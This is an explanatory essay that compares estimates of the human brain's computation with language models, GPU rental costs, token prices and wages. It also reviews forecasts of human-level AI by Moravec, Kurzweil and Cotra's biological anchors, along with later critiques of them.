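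A parameter count is also a poor guide to ability unless the amount of training data is known. throwup238, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that brains have 100 trillion connections and language models at most a trillion, "yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person does". Hinton suggested that GPT-4 might have a better learning algorithm than the brain, but it had also read far more than any person. According to the 2022 post, someone who read nonstop for 80 years would read about 10 billion tokens, at most a tenth of what that year's models were trained on.

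The post gives two possible interpretations of this. Brains may need their huge number of synapses to make up for a shortage of data, or they may learn more from each example. Its author leans towards the second, partly because people can seek out the experiences that teach them most. If the first is even partly true, it helps explain the gap in computation. A brain would use a lot of computation because it is a large network trained on little data, and a smaller network trained on much more data could do some of the same work with less computation.

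A brain and a language model can also be compared by how many times a second they use their synapses or parameters. At eight tokens a second, GPT-3 uses its parameters about 1.5×10^12 times a second. In a brain, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through synapses each second, which is 7 to 700 times as many.

### Was GPT-3's nearness to the brain a coincidence?

GPT-3 was arguably the first AI system whose range of abilities reminded people of a human mind. A participant in an online discussion noticed that GPT-3 seemed to need 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s to work at the brain's speed, about the same as estimates for emulating a brain, and asked whether this was a coincidence.

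Others replied that the numbers were wrong. They said the top of the range came from mistaking the total computation for training GPT-3, about 3×10^23 FLOP, for a rate per second. The brain figures, in their view, estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain rather than to do the same job. They added that fifteen orders of magnitude is hardly a close match, since the speed of a car is within eight orders of magnitude of the speed of light.

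One critic redid the comparison, assuming about 10^12 FLOP per token, a writing speed of one token per second, and 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. By this estimate, GPT-3 uses 100 to 1,000 times less computation than a brain, but the critic still didn't think the two were close by coincidence. The critic's view was that human-like abilities should start to appear as a network's computation approaches the human scale. In 2017, before GPT-2, the critic thought this was about 50% likely, and had since become more confident. A second critic similarly suggested that simple methods such as neural networks need a considerable fraction of the brain's computation to do anything that looks like human thought.

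Their idea is plausible, but GPT-3 is a weak test of it. At human thinking speed, GPT-3 uses about 3×10^12 FLOP/s, which is a third of the brain's computation by the low estimate and a thirty-thousandth by the high one. With a range that wide, almost any result would have counted as "near". The critic also expected abilities to keep improving as developers scaled models up towards the brain's computation, but abilities have improved without a clear rise in FLOP per token.

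## What does a brain's worth of computing cost, and is it cheaper than a wage?

One H100 delivers about 10^15 FLOP/s at its 16-bit peak, which is roughly the middle estimate for the brain, so its hourly rent is roughly the price of an hour of a brain's worth of computing. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals from specialist AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Some sellers charge much more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of time at $5.97 per H100-hour, and Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found prices from $2.20 to $12.29 in July.

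### Renting, buying and powering the chips

The table uses the $2.74 rent, the H100's maximum power of 700 watts, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Spheron's purchase price of $25,000 to $35,000 per card. The last three columns assume 30% utilisation.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100s at peak | Rent per hour at peak | H100s at 30% | Rent per hour at 30% | Electricity per hour at 30% | Purchase price at 30% |
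|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $0.03 | 0.03 | $0.09 | $0.002 | $830–1,170 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 | 3.3 | $9 | $0.23 | $83,000–117,000 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $274 | 330 | $910 | $23 | $8.3–11.7 million |

Electricity accounts for less than 3% of the rent. The card's price, spread over six years of continuous use, comes to 48 to 67 cents an hour. The rent is four to five times the cost of the card and its electricity because it also covers the server, networking, cooling, staff, interest, idle hours and the owner's profit.

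All these costs halve at 8-bit precision. Memory can raise the price far more, because holding one brain-sized network takes 1,250 H100s, which rent for about $3,400 an hour. If a thousand copies share the weights, the price falls to about $6 an hour per copy.

Computing at 16 bits has become cheaper since Carlsmith wrote in 2020, but not dramatically. Matching a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s took ten V100s in 2020, at a cost of $100,000. One H100 now does it for $25,000 to $35,000. A dollar therefore buys three to four times as much computing after six years, a gain of 20% to 25% a year before inflation.

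Rents for AI chips rose during 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes an earlier 40% rise in H100 rents largely to demand for AI models, especially Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its coding agent, Claude Code.

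### Paying by the token

Token prices give a cost for an hour's work that doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power, though only for work that models can already do. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Anthropic's list price is $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If these models need as many tokens as GPT-5 did, an hour's work costs $2 to $20 with Opus and $1 to $10 with Sonnet.

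Those prices leave out input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents' tokens at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, output was 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. Cached input, which is text the servers had already processed, was about 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill. At the highest effort, output was half the bill. The full price is therefore about twice the output price, which brings the range for the two Claude models to $2 to $40 an hour.

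Without caching, input can account for most of the cost of running a model. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed quotes METR's figures for agents that worked on AI research tasks for eight hours at a time. On average, a run read about 29 million tokens, wrote about 499,000 and cost $123, or $15 an hour. Even at Opus 5.5's price, the output would have cost only about $10. METR noted that proper caching could make such runs much cheaper.

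A list price also differs from the seller's computing cost. At 1 to 6×10^11 FLOP per token, a million GPT-5 tokens take 10^17 to 6×10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips serving such models run at 5% to 30% of their peak. A million tokens would then take between 3 minutes and 1.7 hours of one H100's time at 8 bits, which would cost $0.13 to $4.60 at the October 2026 rent. GPT-5's list price was $10 per million output tokens, 2 to 80 times that cost.

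Part of the difference pays for training, research and staff, and part is profit. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect competition to keep prices for open-weight models closer to the cost of the hardware, because any company can run them. Many customers also pay less than the list price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, notes that discounts for stored text, work that can wait and large contracts can reduce it, and that companies may sell below cost to win customers.

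This makes it risky to convert a token bill into hours of chip time. caseymilkweed calculates that $80 of tokens bought about 13 hours' worth of human work in a METR study, or $6 per hour of work, and equates that $6 with half an hour on an H100. The conversion implies a rent of about $12 an hour. At $2.74 an hour, $6 would rent an H100 for more than two hours, even though the work would take the same amount of computation.

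### Comparison with a wage

Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. METR used $143.61 an hour, which is an average Google engineer's salary divided by 2,000 hours. It paid the experts in its eight-hour research tests about $1,855 each, or $232 an hour.

At 30% utilisation, renting a brain's worth of computing costs $9 an hour if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, well below all of these wages, and $910 an hour if it runs at 10^17, well above them. The rent equals a wage of $50 to $100 an hour when the brain estimate is about 5×10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Computing is cheaper than an engineer over most of Carlsmith's range, if someone has software that can do an engineer's work with it. The rent would match a wage below $9 an hour only if the brain estimate were below 10^15 FLOP/s.

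Comparing costs by tokens gives a clearer result for work that models can do. At $2 to $40, tokens cost less than an engineer's hour by all of these figures. METR found that more than 80% of its successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have.

Counting only successful runs, however, understates the cost. If a model succeeds on half its attempts, each success costs twice as much, and someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Ten minutes of checking by an engineer paid $100 an hour adds $17, which can easily exceed the cost of the tokens. For short tasks, this could use up most of the saving.

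Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combines success and cost in what it calls the affordable time horizon. This is the longest task, in human working time, that a model has a better than even chance of completing for no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost. The organisation tested caps from a quarter of the human cost to one thirty-second. Models succeeded less often on longer tasks, but their successes were more likely to stay within the cap.

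### How fast are prices falling?

Token prices have fallen much faster than chip prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost $0.10 in February 2025. In both comparisons, the price fell about fourfold per year, not adjusted for quality.

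Adjusting for quality usually makes the fall steeper, but researchers disagree about how much.

| Source | What it tracks | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token at a fixed level of performance | April 2023 to March 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark, at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
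| Epoch AI | Lowest cost of completing tasks at a fixed level of performance | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token across the models on sale, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |

The price declines behind Epoch AI's median of 50-fold range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. These figures cover only the price per token. A reasoning model can be cheap per token and still cost more per answer because it writes so many tokens.

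Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They estimated how the cost changed over time for models with the same score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included all models, costs fell more slowly, by nearly a factor of two. They also studied a later period than Epoch AI and so missed what may have been an unusually rapid early fall. On a test of graduate-level science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

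They attribute a roughly threefold fall per year to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training and mixture-of-experts designs. Better algorithms contributed more than either cheaper hardware or competition, which helps explain how tokens at a given quality can become cheaper without a matching fall in chip prices.

Over the same period, running the best available models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall even as the cost of running the top-scoring models rises. A task that models have only just learned to do may cost a lot at first and a tenth as much a year later.

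The initial cost is high partly because new abilities depend on longer outputs, according to Epoch AI's reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, lets models do new tasks largely by teaching them to make good use of the extra length. Harder tasks also often require more steps, however good the model is. A worker's hardest tasks may therefore stay expensive to automate well after the easier ones have become cheap.

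Zhu's figure is much lower partly because he followed the whole market, not just the cheapest model at each level. He combined benchmark scores into a single measure of capability, estimated how price rises with it, and tracked the price of a constant amount of capability. All of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, since prices for models already on sale fell only 7% a year. He found no fall from January to July 2026.

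His result depends on how capability is measured. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the analysis it cut the annual fall from 59% to 32%. The weighting of models may matter even more. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, prices fell about 7-fold in a year when each model counted equally and about 21-fold when more heavily used models counted for more. So Zhu's 40% is not strong evidence that customers saw only a small fall.

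The price of a completed task is the most useful measure to compare with a wage. Zhu reported a result for this measure in August 2026 but withdrew it in November. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to earlier months. All his estimates were consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, too few to test that study's 13-fold figure.

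### Would wages follow the price of computing?

If a machine can do a worker's job, an employer has little reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) turns this idea into a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing. The model's other main assumption is that the supply of computing grows without limit.

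Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and growing food, and he suggests that supplementary work might include the arts and hospitality. In his model, computing eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

A person who does an hour of this work saves the computing that would otherwise have done it, and the economy can use that computing for something else. The worker's wage therefore tends towards the value of the computing saved:

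wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to replicate the work

People with several skills earn the most by doing the work that takes the most computing to replicate. If the computing costs $1 for an hour of someone's filing and $40 for an hour of their negotiating, they will negotiate, and their wage will tend towards $40.

In this model, wages stop rising with the economy, but they don't fall to zero, because computing always has other uses. As the supply of computing grows, output grows with it, and labour's share of income tends towards zero.

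Supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but they earn less for it than the computing needed to replace them would cost. If they earned more, automating the work would save money. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper makes the more cautious claim that much of today's work may never be automated.

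Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's FLOP/s only to give a sense of scale. He cites 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s in one place and 10^15 to 10^18 in another, both higher than Carlsmith's range, although Carlsmith's report is one of his two sources. Even multiplied by billions of people, these figures are tiny beside the 10^54 FLOP/s he says computers might reach in the long run. His results don't depend on the brain figure, but it does affect how soon labour's share becomes small. Restrepo puts the world's current computing at 10^21 FLOP/s, while a billion brains at 10^15 each would total 10^24. On those numbers, computing would have to grow a thousandfold to equal a billion people.

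The wage that the formula gives for a brain estimate, such as $9 an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s, is an unreliable forecast of future wages for two reasons. First, the formula requires the computing that the best available program would use, and for an hour-long software task GPT-5 already uses far less than a brain does at 10^15 FLOP/s. Second, the rent would change. If one H100 could replace an engineer paid $100 an hour, employers would bid for H100s until the rent rose well above $2.74 or engineers' pay fell. The 2026 rise in rents may be a small example of this.

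### Scarce computing and comparative advantage

Some people think the scarcity of AI systems' time will protect human work. They rely on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI system that spends its time on bookkeeping can't use that time for cancer research, so it may be better to leave the bookkeeping to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to humans trading with ants, which might be worthwhile because the humans' time has other uses.

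Restrepo accepts that computing has other uses, which is why wages stay above zero in his model, but he denies that people and machines would specialise completely. If people alone did some bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. Machines would therefore do that work too. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it can produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

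Comparative advantage can keep people in work without keeping their wages high. Suppose the computing needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work could produce $5 of output elsewhere. People could still find work as bookkeepers, but employers would have no reason to pay them more than $5 an hour.

The protection scarcity offers also depends on how long it lasts. Computing became scarcer in 2026, as measured by rents, but its supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding by Jason Li that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Because agent capacity grew faster, each unit of computing capacity can run more agents than before.

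In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing will keep growing without limit. Annual gains in performance per dollar for ordinary processors fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. GPUs kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Without further gains in hardware or algorithms, doubling the amount of computing would double its cost.

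They also argue that many tasks still cost orders of magnitude more to do with AI than with people. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that human labour would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. By most measures, language model prices have fallen faster than that, so the delay could be shorter for work done mainly in text.

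What happens to workers during the transition matters more if automation is slow. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of computing limits automation, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If missing algorithms limit it instead, wages can fall suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only a particular group of workers could do.

In either case, Restrepo argues, workers as a group earn more than they did before any automation. They could always set up an economy without AI and earn what they did before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least as much in total in the new economy, though individual workers can still lose. The argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, because an economy without AI would otherwise have to compete with machines for resources such as land and energy. He expects AGI to expand the supply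 of such resources.

Thompson and colleagues are much less sure that workers would benefit. Restrepo's guarantee compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could end up worse off than they are now. They add that the owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid what their work is worth.

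## How has the comparison been used to forecast human-level AI?

The simplest way to turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a forecast is to plot how much computing a fixed sum buys each year, extend the line, and find the year it reaches the estimate. Moravec and Kurzweil did this. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead used the brain estimate to set the size of the model that developers would have to train, and worked out a date from the cost of training it. Newer forecasts rely mostly on what AI systems can already do.

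### Moravec and the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program took about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

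Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chips were equivalent to a computer running 3×10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he gave no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

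He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computing power per dollar seemed to be doubling every year in the late 1990s, and at that rate such machines would appear in the 2020s.

He had made several forecasts before this one. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls how they changed:

| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
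|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |

The first two dates depended on someone paying for a huge machine, and nobody did. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut his assumed price tenfold, but the date hardly moved because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

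The last tenfold increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a collection of replies by the economist Robin Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and unusually optimised, so it may be a poor guide to the cortex. By his neuron count, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too low, though his count implies it was too high by that much. Moravec replied that evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume, not per neuron.

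An instruction is close enough to a FLOP for a rough check on the forecast. At 2026 prices, $1,000 of H100s provides 3 to 4×10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 6 to 8×10^13 at 8 bits. If the computing power that $1,000 buys keeps growing by 20% to 25% a year, it will reach 10^14 FLOP/s between 2027 and 2033. Moravec's date for the hardware may therefore prove nearly right.

### Kurzweil's steeper curve

Kurzweil assumed a higher brain estimate and a faster fall in prices. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to reproduce what every region of the brain does. Simulating each neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19, based on 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection and 1,000 calculations per signal. Using the lower figure, he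 expected a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037.

Kurzweil made a bolder forecast in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), writing that $1,000 would buy 2×10^16 calculations a second by around 2020. The V100 of that time delivered about 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, so the forecast was 2,000 times too high. His forecast of 10^16 for 2023 has also failed. Even in 2026, $1,000 spent on H100s buys 250 to 350 times less than 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

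His price curve accounts for much of the error. He believed that the growth rate of computing was itself increasing, and under his formula, computing per dollar more than doubles each year by 2023. From the V100 in 2020 to the H100 in 2026, computing per dollar actually rose 20% to 25% a year.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, is for what he calls the Singularity, when he expects machine intelligence to transform human life, not for the year a computer matches one brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, which puts all human brains together at 10^26 calculations a second. If $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s and the world spends $10^12 a year on computing, each year's new machines match all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects each year's production to be a billion times greater than that combined capacity.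 On his curve of computing growth, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would move such dates by only about three years, but an error in the curve itself could move them by decades.

### Hardware without software

Neither man thought fast hardware would be enough. Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and considered software more important. He expected engineers to learn to write it by scanning brains and copying how they work, and to have largely mastered it by 2029. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledged this was the more controversial part of his forecast. Moravec expected companies to develop the software by trial and error as they built and sold robots.

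Moravec thought that hardware determined how fast AI improved. His evidence came from fields such as computer vision, chess and speech recognition, where programs had improved as computers got faster. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because progress there seemed to depend on computing power. They worked instead on problems where programs seemed to be limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines might not fix. He also asked whether Moravec would dismiss most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest.

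Moravec explored this idea with a simple model. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a millionth of the computing power they need, and the price of computing halves every year. They will have enough power in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on computers for the rest brings this forward to year 17, and keeping only ten people brings it to year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson replied that the model also needed an estimate of how the rate of discovery depends on both researchers and computing. He noted that if adding researchers never became less productive, the best plan would be to stop research until the hardware was cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

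Later events partly support Hanson. By 2020 anyone with $10,000 could buy a V100, which delivered Moravec's 10^14 operations a second, but nobody had human-level software to run on it. However, the programs that eventually acquired broad knowledge were neural networks that needed enormous amounts of computing to learn it from text.

Neither man included that computing in his date. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, but his date was for the robots' computers. Training GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP, which would take 95 years on a machine running at 10^14 FLOP/s.

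### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made training the centre of the forecast. As the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy had asked her to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her forecast was for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her main calculation, the brain estimate sets the size of a neural network, the size determines how much computation it takes to train, and the forecast date is when some developer could afford that much. The formula is:

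training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per training example × number of training examples

A "second of thought" is what the model does in one second at human speed. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. She used 10^16 FLOP/s for the model because she judged the neural networks of 2020 less sophisticated than the brain.

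The number of training examples a model needs depends on how many parameters it has. Neural networks typically do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra estimated that running a model 0.1 to 10 times a second would match the speed of human speech, reading and reactions. A model that uses 10^16 FLOP/s would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3×10^14, slightly below her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. She assumed that the number of examples grows as roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many examples.

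Cotra calls the remaining term, seconds per training example, the effective horizon length. It is roughly how long the model has to work before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that plans a research project might get it only after months. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year.

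For medium horizons, her median training requirement is 3×10^34 FLOP. That corresponds to 10^16 FLOP per second of thought, 9 hours (about 3×10^4 seconds) per example, and roughly 10^14 examples.

She combined these three cases with three other "anchors", each a different way to estimate the training requirement from biology:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
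|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a brain does over a human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Model at 10^16 FLOP/s, 32 seconds per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Same speed, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Model at 10^16 FLOP/s, 9 hours per example | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Model at 10^16 FLOP/s, a year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
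| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

The first five anchors, which together have 80% of the weight, all depend on the human brain estimate. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines need many more examples than people to learn a skill. She also reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already.

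She gave arguments for both short and long horizons. Learning to predict what comes next may teach a model most of what it needs, so longer tasks may need little extra training. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat people at games of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. But a transformative model may have to learn how to pick up complex skills over months, an ability that evolution may have selected for in people over generations. Even if only 1% of the training examples lasted a year, the average length would be more than three days.

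Cotra illustrated the difficulty with another calculation. Suppose a fixed share of the training examples is on the shortest timescale, the same share of the rest is on the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and nobody knew which share was closer to the truth.

To turn a training requirement into a date, she projected how quickly algorithms would improve and chips would become cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. Her median estimate was 2052.

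### How far does the brain estimate move the date?

Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms into "effective computation", in which an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a result counts the same as twice as much hardware. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate assumed in Cotra's model, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude each year. At 10.7-fold, the rate Epoch AI later measured, it gains 1.03. Dividing a change in the training requirement, in orders of magnitude, by the annual gain gives the number of years the forecast shifts.

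| Change in assumption | Change in training FLOP | Shift at 3.6-fold a year | Shift at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate ten times higher, same training data | 10 | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Brain estimate of 10^17 instead of 10^13, same training data | 10^4 | 7 years | 4 years |
| The same, with data growing as the 0.8 power of model size | 10^7.2 | 13 years | 7 years |
| The same, with data growing in proportion to model size | 10^8 | 14 years | 8 years |
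| Horizon of a year instead of 32 seconds | 10^6 | 11 years | 6 years |
| Evolution anchor instead of lifetime anchor | 10^13 | 23 years | 13 years |

Changing the brain estimate by a factor of 10,000 shifts the forecast date for human-level AI by only 4 to 7 years if the amount of training data is fixed. The shift roughly doubles if larger models need more data, as Cotra assumed, because a higher brain estimate then also increases the amount of data needed.

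The growth rate matters at least as much. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. This difference is larger than the effect of the whole mechanistic range with fixed data. The calculation also assumes constant growth. If growth slowed after 2030, for instance, any disagreement about the brain's computing power would shift later dates by more than the table shows.

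### What happened after 2020

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander asks why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late when so many of her other assumptions held up. She had expected AI to improve mainly because developers trained larger models with more computation, and it did. (She moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.)

His main evidence is John Crox's 2025 assessment of a model by Tom Davidson. In 2023, Davidson had extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up AI research, which brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. Both models assumed that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox found from Epoch AI's data that it grew 10.7-fold. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030.

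The 10.7-fold growth is the product of a 3.6-fold annual increase in the computation used for training and a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. Cotra's assumed total was also 3.6-fold, by coincidence. The two models assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year, which leaves roughly 2.8-fold annual growth for everything else. Underestimating progress in algorithms therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

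Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Later research found that apparent progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and AlexNet's task was easy. Her assumption of slower progress explains less than a third of this error, since even the study's own rate was only about 1.7-fold a year.

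Alexander's comparison tests the growth rates but not the brain estimate. GPT-5, run at human thinking speed, uses 2,000 to 12,000 times less computing power than the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra assumed for a transformative model. Kimi K3 has about a hundredth of the parameters she assumed. Neither model is transformative in her sense, so neither shows that her figure is wrong. But her framework implied that the best models of 2020 were only somewhat more capable than bees and well below mice. GPT-5 can also do far more than GPT-3 with about as much computation per token. Her estimate of the necessary model size now looks more likely to be too high than too low. If a model a thousandth of that size were enough, the forecast date would be about ten years earlier at her growth rate and about five years earlier at the observed one.

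David Schneider-Joseph criticized how Cotra compared 2020's algorithms with the brain, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). He wrote that she estimated the algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse, give or take one. Her final calculation used an adjustment of one order of magnitude. Her reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the V100's computation per watt. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these provide little information about the machine learning of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

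If so, the model is inconsistent. Algorithms that improve by even 30% a year become about 190 times as efficient in twenty years, so the same rating can't be right for both 2000 and 2020. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it. The inconsistency does not show whether the true gap in 2020 was larger or smaller than Cotra thought.

Alexander also argues that AI progress has narrowed the range of plausible horizons. METR's tests show that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, so he rules out the short horizon. He also doubts that AI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of work behind each training example. A model trained with short horizons might still learn to do long tasks,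 as she expected to some extent, so METR's results don't settle which horizon was right.

### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about AI risk, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected someone to find a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could in 1920, a change that can't be described as steady improvement in existing machines.

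*Bio Anchors*, an index of Alexander's writing on the subject, includes a challenge from Yudkowsky to play Go at a professional level using only the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion in 2016. The computation needed for a task would fall by a factor of 8 to 16 over ten years if it halved roughly every two and a half to three years. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, so a modest amount of extra hardware would hardly have made up for the missing ideas.

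A defender of Cotra's report replied that Yudkowsky had treated it as an attempt to pinpoint the date, when it works better as an upper bound. If training a brain-sized network by known methods would succeed by a certain date, a better method could only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky himself expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought people would probably find a new method if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect it sooner, but that no such change of method has happened. Progress came sooner because the existing approach improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

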